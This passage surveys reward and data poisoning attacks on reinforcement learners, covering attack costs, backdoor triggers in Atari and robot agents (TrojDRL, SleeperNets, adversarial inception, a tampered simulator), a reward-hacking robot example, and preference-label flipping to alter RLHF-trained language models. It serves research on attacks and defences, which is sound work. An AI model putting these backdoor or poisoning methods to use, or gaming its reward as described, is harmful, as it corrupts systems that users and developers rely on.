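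Their proof that changing rewards alone can't always succeed under these rules uses a counterexample with two states and two-step episodes. Staying in state 1 earns 0.25 on average, staying in state 2 earns 0.6, and switching from either state earns 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays twice earns 0.5. If it switches and then stays, it earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reduces the switching reward to 0, because the attacker may not alter the 0.6 for staying in state 2.

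An attack that only changes actions fails in the same example. The attacker can turn an attempted switch into a stay, but the agent then earns 0.5 whether it tries to switch or stay, so it has no reason to prefer staying.

The attack succeeds when the attacker both turns the attempted switch into a stay and reports a reward of 0 for it. An attempted switch followed by a stay then earns 0.25, which is less than 0.5. This works for any target policy if the average rewards are positive, and the attacker doesn't need to know the MDP. If the victim's learning algorithm is about as efficient as theory allows, the number of altered rewards and actions grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 changes in a million episodes and 10,000 in 100 million. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every such learner with a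 number of changes that grows more slowly than this, because at least one existing algorithm withstands smaller amounts of corruption.

If altered rewards may leave the normal range, the attacker can succeed with penalties alone, and the total change to the rewards is again of order √T. In the example, a reward of −0.2 for switching reduces the total for switching and then staying to 0.4.

None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues, because their attacker follows different rules. It can change each reward only by a limited amount, but it may push rewards outside the normal range, raise the rewards for the wanted actions, and keep doing so forever. Even within the normal range, an attacker who could alter every reward in Rangi and colleagues' example could make any target policy the best one by reporting 1 for each wanted action and 0 for everything else. Always staying would then earn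 2, and any other behaviour would earn at most 1. But the total change would grow in proportion to T, so Rangi and colleagues' impossibility result rules out only attacks whose total change grows more slowly than T.

### Which tasks can be attacked cheaply?

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for whether an attacker can poison a task with a small change to the rewards. The test applies to linear MDPs, in which a list of d numbers called features, φ(s,a), describes each action in each state. The expected reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θₕ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A tabular MDP is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

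For a target policy π†, the test searches for false reward weights θ†ₕ that give the wanted actions the largest possible lead, m, over all others:

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{m,\,\theta^\dagger}\; m \quad \text{subject to} \quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge m + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \;\text{ for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s) \\ & (\theta_h^\dagger-\theta_h)^\top \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) = 0 \\ & \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt{d} \end{aligned}$$

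The first line requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least m. The second leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so that the attacker alters nothing while the agent follows the target policy. These two conditions apply only in states reachable under that policy. The third line keeps the false weights within the limit that linear MDPs set for true ones. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution when there are finitely many states and actions.

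If the largest lead is positive, the task is attackable: for any learner whose average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. If the largest lead is zero or negative, no such guarantee exists. In Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, the largest lead is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

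Features shared between actions can protect a task from attack. In a tabular MDP, an attacker can change one reward without affecting the others, but in a linear MDP, a learner that sees a lower reward for one action also expects lower rewards for similar actions. If a good action's features are a weighted sum of the wanted actions' features, the second constraint, which fixes the wanted actions' rewards, also fixes the good action's reward, so the attacker can't make it look worse.

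Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call tasks that fail the test "intrinsically robust", but their proof shows only that low-budget attacks fail against one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB. Other learners might be easier to fool. A task may also be robust for one target policy but attackable for a slightly different one that suits the attacker almost as well.

The test assumes that the attacker knows the task. For an attacker who doesn't, the paper proposes a two-stage attack that first steers the agent with estimated rewards and then penalises unwanted actions. Under a long list of assumptions, its cost grows no faster than T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for an attack whose cost grows as √T.

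### Testing the prediction on three control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a model to find features that make a task approximately linear. They did this for three standard simulations and collected 100 versions of each task that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. Each attack ran for up to 20,000 episodes.

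The attacks have two measures of success. The cost measure counts an attack as successful if the total change to the rewards levelled off, which suggests that the agent had stopped resisting. The policy measure requires the victim's policy to have approached the target. The table gives the percentages by cost first, then by policy.

| Task | What the attacker wanted | Attack succeeded in "vulnerable" versions | Attack failed in "robust" versions |
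|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100 / 100 | 94 / 91 |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100 / 98 | 92 / 88 |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 100 / 97 | 95 / 93 |

The prediction was right in most cases, though 5% to 12% of attacks on "robust" versions succeeded. The label applies to a learned approximation of the task, not to the task itself. The feature-learning method is partly random, so the same task was labeled vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. These results therefore don't show whether the original Half-Cheetah simulation is safe. The paper acknowledges that its theory may offer no guarantee for the original environments, but its conclusion describes the test as accurately predicting attack success in them.

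The policy measure is also imperfect because it compares the weights of two neural networks. Networks with different weights can behave alike, so some attacks counted as failures may have produced the behaviour the attacker wanted.

### Changing the rewards in a fixed dataset

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset can see all the rewards in advance and choose every change at once. In Ma and colleagues' attack, the victim estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards from the data, then calculates the best policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes the target policy the best by a chosen margin. This is also a convex problem, whether the attacker measures the change in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

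An attacker who can change the rewards freely can always find rewards that favour the target policy. With the transitions fixed, every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards, so the attacker can choose Q-values that favour that policy and work backwards to the rewards, much as Zhang and colleagues do.

Let G be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. The smallest ℓ∞ change that is enough for the attack lies between (1−γ)G/2 and (1+γ)G/2, however many records the dataset has. The limits for online learning contain the same factors, 1−γ and 1+γ. For T records, the upper limit grows in proportion to √T if the attacker measures the change in ℓ2, and in proportion to T if the attacker measures it in ℓ1.

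In the example with states A and B, Ma and colleagues make the agent always move, with a margin of 1. The smallest change that does this, measured in the ℓ2 norm, swaps the rewards so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. Each of the four records changes by 1, which is between the limits of 0.1 and 1.9 for G = 2.

The changes can be much smaller relative to the rewards. In a simulation of a vehicle that should drive to a fixed point, the attacker altered 400 recorded rewards and made the vehicle stop near a different point. The change had an ℓ2 norm of 0.73 and the rewards had one of 112.94, so the typical change was about 0.04 and the typical reward size was 5.6.

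By contrast, when Ma and colleagues redirected an agent through a grid of squares, they changed one reward by 2.139. The total change was 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

Their victim also needs unusually little evidence, since it will adopt an action recorded only once in a given state if the recorded reward is good enough. Modern offline algorithms are "pessimistic", meaning that they avoid behaviour that has little support in the data. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes them harder to mislead. An online attacker can keep the agent from ever discovering good behaviour, but an offline agent's data can still show what an expert did, even if the recorded rewards are false.

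In Xu and colleagues' policy contrast attack, the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use, can't observe the training, and has limits on both the largest change to any reward and the total change. The attacker assumes only that the victim will learn nearly the best policy that the data support. The attacker looks for good and bad policies among those the data support, then changes the rewards so that the good ones look bad and the bad ones look good.

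If the assumption holds, a pessimistic learner will adopt one of the bad policies because that policy now appears to be among the best. This requires the dataset to contain enough bad behaviour. If the dataset records only experts, every policy it supports may be fairly good, in which case false rewards can do little harm.

The attack lowered performance in most tests on standard datasets and was much more effective than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards. Researchers had used random flipping to test supposedly robust algorithms, so those tests may have made the algorithms look safer than they were. This attack aims only to make the agent perform badly, whereas Ma and colleagues' method aims to make it learn a particular policy.

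### Deep learners that gather their own data

The thresholds for Q-tables don't apply to agents that use neural networks online, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues tested two black-box attacks. Both start with a randomly generated policy:

- The action evasion attack lowers the reward whenever the agent takes the action that the random policy would take. In a maze, this will probably rule out the right direction at one or more crossroads, so the agent may never find the exit.
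- The action inducing attack lowers the reward whenever the agent takes any other action. It suits tasks such as a maze without walls, where an agent can easily find a way around a single forbidden direction.

When actions are continuous, the attacks treat any action close enough to the random policy's action as identical to it. On one task, the agents rarely took the penalised actions after a few rounds of training, so the attacker had little left to change. The same effect limits how much Rangi and colleagues' attacks have to change.

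Xu and colleagues tried the attacks on eight tasks and six learning algorithms, corrupting between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. In most cases, at least one attack greatly reduced the performance of the best policy the agent learned. Neither attack did much harm to one type of DQN learning to land a simulated spacecraft. Changing rewards at random times was usually least effective. If all episodes have the same length, adding the same amount to rewards at random times raises every policy's expected return equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

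These attacks change few rewards, but they change each one by a large amount. Small changes had little effect, so Xu and colleagues set the limit above the average range of rewards per step. In a game where the reward at every step is between 0 and 1, that limit would be more than 1. By comparison, the usual image bound of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range.

Xu and colleagues state that their attacks can't induce a chosen target policy. Xu and Singh later proposed a black-box method that can, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used it as a baseline.

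Choosing the right moment can matter more than changing many rewards. In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attacked an agent that controls a simulated wireless network. The agent uses two networks to estimate Q-values, and the attacker can read both. The attacker lowers the reward, with a fixed probability, only when the difference between the two estimates is in the top quarter of recent differences. A difference that large suggests that the agent's estimate of its action's value is uncertain.

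With that probability set to one half, the attack alters about one step in eight. It still reduced the network's data rate more than an attack on every second step did. However, the attacker needs access to the agent's internal estimates, and the results cover only one algorithm in one simulated network.

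## Can hidden triggers be planted when rewards must stay within their normal range?

The reward attacks above change how an agent behaves in situations it would meet anyway. A backdoor attacker instead wants the agent to behave normally until a trigger appears, and then to take a chosen target action whatever the consequences. With an image classifier, the attacker can add a small patch to some training images and change their labels to the target class. Much the same method works for behaviour cloning, where recorded actions serve as labels. An agent that learns by trial and error has no labels to change, so the attacker must also make the target action seem rewarding whenever the patch is visible.

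Early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learners planted hidden triggers by altering rewards. These attacks fail on many tasks if the altered rewards must stay within the environment's normal range. Attackers can still succeed if they can also rewrite the agent's recorded actions, or if they control the simulator it trains in.

### A patch and a false reward

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) present in *TrojDRL* what they believe is the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. They attacked agents learning to play six Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good each state is. The attacker added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to the top-left corner of some frames and set the reward for those frames to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise.

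The penalty is there because the algorithm judges an action by comparing its result with the estimated value of the state. If every patched frame brought a high reward, the agent would learn that patched frames are good, but not that any one action is better than the others.

The paper considers a strong attacker, such as a company that trains agents for others, and a weak one, such as the supplier of a tampered training environment. The strong attacker can also override the agent's actions, which guarantees that the agent tries the target action often enough to learn about it. Both attackers succeeded, and targeted attacks needed as few as 20,000 patched frames out of 80 million (0.025%). The agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the patch.

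On Breakout, a clean agent that saw the patch in every frame lasted 723 frames on average before losing a life. The poisoned agents lasted 24 frames with the strong attack and 26 with the weak one. Without the patch, they lasted about as long as the clean agent.

A rate of 0.025% is far below the 1% that is common in image poisoning, but agents see so much more data that it still amounts to 20,000 frames, 40 times the number of images in 1% of CIFAR-10. The attacker also benefits because patched frames never occur in normal play, so nothing else in training directly contradicts what the agent learns about them from the poisoned data.

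### Choosing the steps that matter

A wrong action at the start of a Breakout game may do the agent no harm. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore poisons only the steps where the target action would do the most damage. The attacker measures this damage by the action gap between the best action and the target action. The attacker poisons a step only if its gap is among the largest seen so far, and uses the same rule after training to decide when to show the trigger.

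With 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps poisoned, the agents took the target action every time they saw the trigger in Pong, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Showing the trigger on 0.5% to 5% of frames lowered their scores by 76% to 100%. Cui and colleagues argue that evaluating a backdoor in reinforcement learning requires measuring this drop in score as well as the success rate, whereas the success rate is enough in image classification.

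The attacker is "black-box" in that they do not know the victim's learning algorithm, but they can practise without limit in a simulator of the clean task. They also tune the trigger so that the policy's gradients on patched frames resemble those on clean frames. This is similar to gradient matching, except that the gradients are matched to those of the victim's ordinary training rather than those of a separate goal.

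Much of the attack's strength seems to come from that tuning. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested a version with a hand-made trigger, which succeeded only 47% of the time on Q\*bert and 0.2% on Highway Merge, a simple driving simulation. The same researchers later suggested that the most important states are the hardest to poison. That fits the theory of action gaps, since the more the agent loses by taking the target action, the larger the false reward must be.

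### Matching the reward to what is at stake

Rathbun and colleagues proved that a fixed bonus of c for the target action and a fixed penalty of c for the others can't work on every task. The bonus and penalty may be too small to outweigh the later rewards from another action. They can also distort normal behaviour, because an agent that takes the target action whenever the trigger appears may learn to prolong the episode to collect more bonuses. If the bonus is 40 and the attacker poisons 0.5% of steps, each extra step is worth 0.2 on average.

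Their attack, also called SleeperNets, adjusts the false reward to the value of the next state:

$$R'(s_\delta, a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

Here s_δ is a state with the trigger, a⁺ is the target action and s′ is the next state. The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the agent's expected return from s′ onward. To calculate an action's value, the agent adds γV(s′) to the reward, which cancels the second term. The target action therefore has a value of exactly 1 and every other action 0, whatever their true values. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier so that the false reward doesn't distort the value of the preceding state.

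The paper proves that the best policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is still the best policy for the original task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that states with the trigger never occur naturally. The attacker needs access to the machine that trains the agent. The attacker edits the stored data after each episode, when the later rewards are known and the value of the next state, V(s′), is easy to estimate.

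SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time on all six tasks in the paper, which included a car-racing game and simulated bitcoin trading. When TrojDRL could not override the agent's actions, its success rate ranged from 57% on Highway Merge to 99.8% on Breakout. When the trigger was absent, agents poisoned by SleeperNets earned at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return.

The formula may not fully explain the attack's success. In a further test on Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues switched off the value term on the triggered step, and the attack still succeeded nearly every time with a fixed reward of 20. Editing the data after the episode and correcting the preceding reward were apparently enough. But a good agent earns only about 15 in a whole episode of that task, so a single reward of 20 would look very strange to anyone who checked.

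### A reward of 1 against a future worth 99

Rathbun and colleagues named the unlimited size of the false rewards as their attack's main limitation. In their later paper on adversarial inception, they examine what happens when the victim enforces the environment's normal reward range by clipping rewards or checking that they fall within it. On Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unrestricted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6.

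The later paper groups TrojDRL with attacks that ignore these limits, which is a little unfair because Kiourti and colleagues scaled rewards to between −1 and 1 and deliberately kept their false rewards of ±1 in that range. However, a reward of −1 would still fail the check in a game such as Q\*bert, which never gives negative rewards.

A small example shows why the range matters. An agent in a starting state has two actions. The good action leads to a state that pays 1 at every step forever, and the target action ends the episode with nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the good action is worth

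$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.99}{0.01} = 99$$

and the target action is worth 0. Suppose the trigger appears in the starting state and the attacker can alter only the reward for that step. The table shows what each action then seems to be worth.

| Attack | Target action | Good action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus or penalty of 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Fixed bonus or penalty of 50 | 50 | 49 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 |
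| Any of these, with rewards clipped to between 0 and 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Rewards clipped, but recorded actions rewritten | 100 | 99 |

A fixed change to the reward must exceed 49.5 to work. SleeperNets computes the right change automatically, but only by reporting a reward of −99 for the good action. If the victim clips rewards, the attacker can raise the target action's reward by at most 1 and cannot lower the good action's immediate reward, which is already 0. In this example, the attack then fails for any γ above one half.

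Overriding the agent's actions, as the strong version of TrojDRL does, doesn't help the attack. The agent tries the target action more often but learns each time that it brings no benefit.

A backdoor attacker is weaker here than the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work on Q-learning, who could alter every reward the agent received. Small changes at every step add up to a large change in return. A backdoor attacker mainly alters rewards on the rare steps with a trigger, so one false reward may have to outweigh all the rewards that follow.

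### Rewriting what the agent did

Adversarial inception gets around the limit by falsifying the record of the agent's actions. If the agent took the good action in the starting state, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the altered data, the target action is followed by a reward of 1 at every step, so it appears to be worth 99, plus a false reward of 1. No reward in the record exceeds the normal range, because the agent did earn the high return, but with a different action.

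Rathbun and colleagues proved that this works on any task with a finite choice of actions, at least in an idealised version where the attacker knows every Q-value. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s without the trigger. With the trigger, the target action inherits the value of the best action, so that

$$Q(s_\delta, a^+) = \max_{a'} Q(s, a') + b \;\ge\; Q(s, a) - p = Q(s_\delta, a)$$

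for every other action a. The bonus b and the penalty p come from rewards within the normal range. Neither is ever negative, so the target action is always at least as good as the alternatives. The best policy without the trigger stays the same as before.

In practice, the attacker doesn't know the Q-values, so it trains a separate network to estimate them while the victim learns. It uses the estimates to find steps where the agent did unusually well, which are worth relabelling, and steps where the agent did unusually badly, which make the other actions look worse. The attacker needs the same access to stored training data as in SleeperNets, plus the ability to change actions.

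Rangi and colleagues had similarly concluded that, in attacks without triggers, an attacker whose rewards must look normal may need to change actions as well. Their attacker changes what the agent actually does, while the attacker here changes only the record.

Rewriting actions makes the attack similar to the original backdoors in image classifiers, where the attacker adds a patch to an image and replaces its label. The attacker can use any image, because the classifier is trained to predict whatever label the image has. In reinforcement learning, the training effect of an action depends on the rewards that followed it, so the attacker has to choose steps that were followed by high rewards.

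### Results under the range limit

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks on seven tasks, requiring every altered reward to stay within the range of rewards already seen in training. They set the earlier attacks to use as much of that range as possible. The table shows how often victims trained with PPO took the target action when they saw the trigger, as a percentage averaged over five training runs.

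| Task | Steps poisoned | Adversarial inception | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100 | 55.6 | 22.5 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100 | 87.0 | 54.0 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Safety Car is a simulated robot car, and in CAGE-2 the agent defends a computer network. SleeperNets had reached 100% on Highway Merge without the limit, so keeping rewards within their normal range made the attack almost completely ineffective there.

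The limit made almost no difference on Breakout, where the target action was to do nothing. A player can usually stand still for several frames without losing anything, so the action gap is small and a reward of 1 is enough to close it. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the game, so the gap can be much larger. A range check therefore protects an agent best in games where a single wrong action does the most harm.

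Keeping rewards within their normal range didn't reliably stop the attacks in Frogger. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of steps, SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time and TrojDRL 44%, compared with 0% and 4% at 0.3%. The paper doesn't explain why poisoning fewer steps worked better.

The attack's success depended mainly on rewriting actions. On CAGE-2, a version that chose steps and altered rewards in the same way but left the recorded actions unchanged succeeded less than 5% of the time. The full attack rewrote about half of the actions on poisoned steps in most tasks, and about 87% by the end of training on CAGE-2.

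The results on CAGE-2 and Highway Merge varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 23 percentage points respectively. On CAGE-2, halving the poisoning rate to 0.5% cut the success rate to about 30%, while raising the poisoning rate to 1.5% increased the success rate to 100%.

Highway Merge is hard to attack. Its rewards are all positive, so the attacker cannot impose real penalties, and training lasts only 100,000 steps, which leaves little time to estimate Q-values. An attacker whose network had already learned the clean task succeeded 93% of the time. As with images, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The 10% rate in Highway Merge amounts to 10,000 steps, fewer than the 45,000 poisoned in Q\*bert at a rate of 0.3%.

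The attack did little harm to normal performance. It also worked on a DQN playing Q\*bert. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the DQN took the target action 93% of the time when the trigger was present, and it scored about the same as a clean DQN when the trigger was absent.

### A simulator that never touches the rewards

*Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, states that planting them requires the ability to alter both states and rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can plant a backdoor without altering rewards. Their attacker develops a simulator that other people use to train robots. Such a simulator typically receives an action and returns the next state, and the victim's own program calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change the reward, and doesn't know what task the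 victim is training the robot for.

The attack, called Daze, makes every action except the target action lead to lower rewards, rather than raising the reward for the target action. If the agent sees the trigger and takes the target action, the simulator ignores that action and lets the agent continue as if the trigger had never appeared. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. The victim's program then correctly reports the resulting poor rewards.

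In the two-action example, the target action is now worth 99 because the agent then chooses again without the trigger and picks the good action. Ignoring the trigger leads to a random choice between prospering and ending the episode, which is worth 49.5 on average. A reward limit has no effect here because every reward is genuine.

The proof assumes that the best way to do the task never includes acting at random, which is reasonable for most robots. A large action gap protects an agent against bounded changes to its rewards, but not against this attack. The more the agent would lose by acting at random, the more the attack punishes it for ignoring the trigger.

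Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three standard simulated robots with continuous actions, with the trigger on 1% of steps. They counted an action as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target. Daze's success rates were 92% for a running "cheetah", 94% for a hopping leg and 99% for a reaching arm. The researchers' adaptations of TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions had success rates between 0% and 66%. These lower rates may reflect the adaptations more than the original attacks, which were designed for a short list of possible actions. The trigger was an extra number attached to each observation, so these tests don't show whether the robots would have recognised a realistic trigger.

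On four Atari games, Daze used a 6-by-6-pixel patch as the trigger and succeeded 98% to 99.9% of the time with 0.3% of steps poisoned. Attacks that alter rewards had similar results. However, the comparison with adversarial inception may not be at equal poisoning rates, because the normal game scores listed for that attack match those the earlier paper reported at lower rates.

The researchers also trained two real robots in simulation, using images from depth cameras. One had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and the other had to carry a ball to a table. In simulation, the backdoor worked 92% and 93% of the time, respectively. The researchers then demonstrated the attack on the physical robots. In one demonstration, the first robot accelerated into the one it was supposed to avoid after the trigger appeared. They also recorded the first robot's speed with and without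 the trigger. These results show that the backdoor can work on physical robots, but not how often it does.

### When the attacker controls only the camera

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on a small wheeled robot that steers with a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances. An attacker can place a printed patch on the floor where the camera will see it, but can't control the scanner's readings, so the same patch appears alongside different distance readings each time. The researchers therefore used a generative model to produce many varied patches during training, so that the policy would learn to react to a family of them.

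The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without the patch and how often it carried out the attacker's chosen movement when the patch was present. The robot learned with PPO, and 5% of its training steps were poisoned.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Obeyed the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
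| Varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% |

With TRPO, a related learning algorithm, the new attack succeeded 76% of the time, while the earlier ones succeeded 12% to 47% of the time. SleeperNets had succeeded every time on the six simulated tasks in its original paper, where nothing limited the false rewards, but it came last on the real robot with both algorithms.

The stated threat model allows the attacker only to add visual triggers to a small share of the training data. But the method also adds a term to the victim's training that pushes the policy directly towards the target movement whenever the trigger is visible. This requires control over part of the training program, which goes beyond data poisoning. The attack needs no false rewards because the extra term serves as a label.

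This extra access can't fully explain the attack's success. With the same extra term but a single fixed patch, the success rate fell to 43%, lower than BadRL's. Choosing the poisoned steps at random, instead of choosing those where the agent did much better or worse than expected, reduced the success rate to 52%.

Foley and colleagues' watermark on Breakout also worked without false rewards, because their attacker could read the agent's parameters and perturb frames to push those parameters in the right direction. Attackers thus need to make the target action rewarding when they can influence the agent only through its own experience. Image poisoning has no equivalent requirement, because a false label is enough.

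### Triggers that unfold over time

The patches came from image classification, as did the idea of poisoning only a small share of the data. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defending agents against backdoors, distinguishes these patches from triggers that consist of another agent's behaviour. In a two-player game, the trigger can be a particular series of moves by the opponent. The attacker can then set it off just by playing against the victim, without needing access to what the victim sees.

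Other researchers have spread a trigger over several observations, none of which activates the backdoor by itself, or trained agents with a memory to keep misbehaving after the trigger disappears. A classifier that judges each picture separately can't have either kind of backdoor.

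## How does exploiting the reward function differ from perturbing data?

Most reward attacks falsify the reward values that the environment sends to the agent. An attacker can also influence the agent's rewards without falsifying them, and a badly designed reward function can cause unintended behavior even without an attacker.

Suppose an office robot learns to carry parcels from a loading dock to the mail room. It earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per minute. The trip takes 3 minutes through a corridor and 6 minutes through the lobby, so the corridor is worth 7 points and the lobby 4. The owner of a shop in the lobby wants the robot to take the lobby route because people stop to look at it.

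The building manager may have no formula for the points and instead ask staff which of two recorded trips was better, then fit a reward function to their answers. A shop owner with access to the answers can carry out preference poisoning by reversing some of them until lobby trips get the higher score.

If the formula is fixed, the shop owner can leave boxes in the corridor while the robot trains. A robot that finds the corridor blocked has to turn back and use the lobby, so the trip takes 9 minutes and earns 1 point. If the corridor is blocked on a share p of trips, choosing it earns 7 − 6p points on average, so the lobby becomes the better choice once p exceeds one half. In this attack, called environment poisoning, every reward the robot receives is correct.

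Now suppose nobody interferes, but the program awards the 10 points whenever any scanner reads the parcel's label. The shop has a scanner and is 2 minutes away. Taking parcels there is worth 8 points, so the robot learns to do that, and the mail room gets no parcels. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

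Developers of language models often use learned rewards, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score R. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, explain, the usual method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

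$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

If 90 of 100 raters prefer the robot's corridor trip to its lobby trip, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. An attacker who reverses 5 of those 90 answers reduces the difference to ln(85/15), or about 1.7, but would have to reverse 41 to give the lobby trip the higher score.

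A label has only two possible values, so an attacker can't change it slightly. If the values are +1 and −1, every flip changes the label by 2. The ℓ∞ norm of the attack is then 2 whether the attacker flips one label or all of them, and the ℓ1 norm is twice the number of flips. Researchers therefore count flips, which amounts to an ℓ0 budget.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

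$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

### How many flips does an attacker need?

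An attacker who uses gradient matching on images can align the gradients only at the parameters they have, and the alignment may not last as training changes them. Flipping preference labels avoids this problem in simple models. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies DPO with log-linear policies, where the score that determines an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by the same vector whatever the parameters are.

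To make the victim learn particular parameters, the attacker needs flips whose shifts cancel g†, the gradient of the clean loss at those parameters. No single shift is longer than 2β if the features have length at most 1, so the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 2, that is at least 10. The paper also gives a condition under which no set of K flips can reach the target exactly:

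$$\|g^\dagger\|_2 > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2$$

V is the matrix whose columns are the shifts, and ‖V‖₂ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. Shifts that point in many different directions give a small ‖V‖₂ because they don't add up to a large shift in any one direction. This is the nearest equivalent to the safe threshold for Q-learning, since it rules out every attack within the budget.

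The paper tested two search algorithms on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In a sample of 50 pairs, both found all 7 flips of a planted attack. The authors had chosen a target that those 7 flips would reach, so the test doesn't show how many flips a realistic goal would take.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) report in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that crude attacks flip many labels unnecessarily. Their reward model is a weighted sum of n fixed features, fitted to N pairs of answers. Let Φ be the n × N matrix of feature differences between the two answers in each pair, and ζ the list of changes to the label probabilities. Any two attacks with the same Φζ produce the same reward model, so the attacker can start from an attack that works and solve a convex problem to find the smallest ζ with the same Φζ. This shrinks the attack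 most when there are far more pairs than features, which they say is common in practice.

A norm does apply to ζ, because the theory lets the attacker change the probability of a label by any amount. A real annotator can only flip labels, so in practice the size of the attack is again measured by the number of labels flipped.

An attacker may also be able to add new pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added 2,000 pairs to a standard preference dataset, and these made up 4.6% of the total. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical result that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

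### Choosing which labels to flip

Wang and colleagues tried to make a language model give longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by length. They trained LLaMA-7B on a safety dataset in which raters had marked the less harmful of two answers. Their method, RankPoison, selects the pairs to flip in three steps:

1. The attacker keeps only pairs in which the rejected answer is longer.
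2. The attacker discards pairs to which a clean reward model gives very different scores, because flipping those would do the most damage to the safety training.
3. The attacker flips the remaining pairs with the largest differences in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The poisoned model's answers averaged 86 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 63 for the clean model, and were longer on 73% of prompts, where a figure near 50% would mean no effect. When the attacker skipped the last two steps and flipped pairs at random, the answers averaged 74 tokens and were longer on 57% of prompts.

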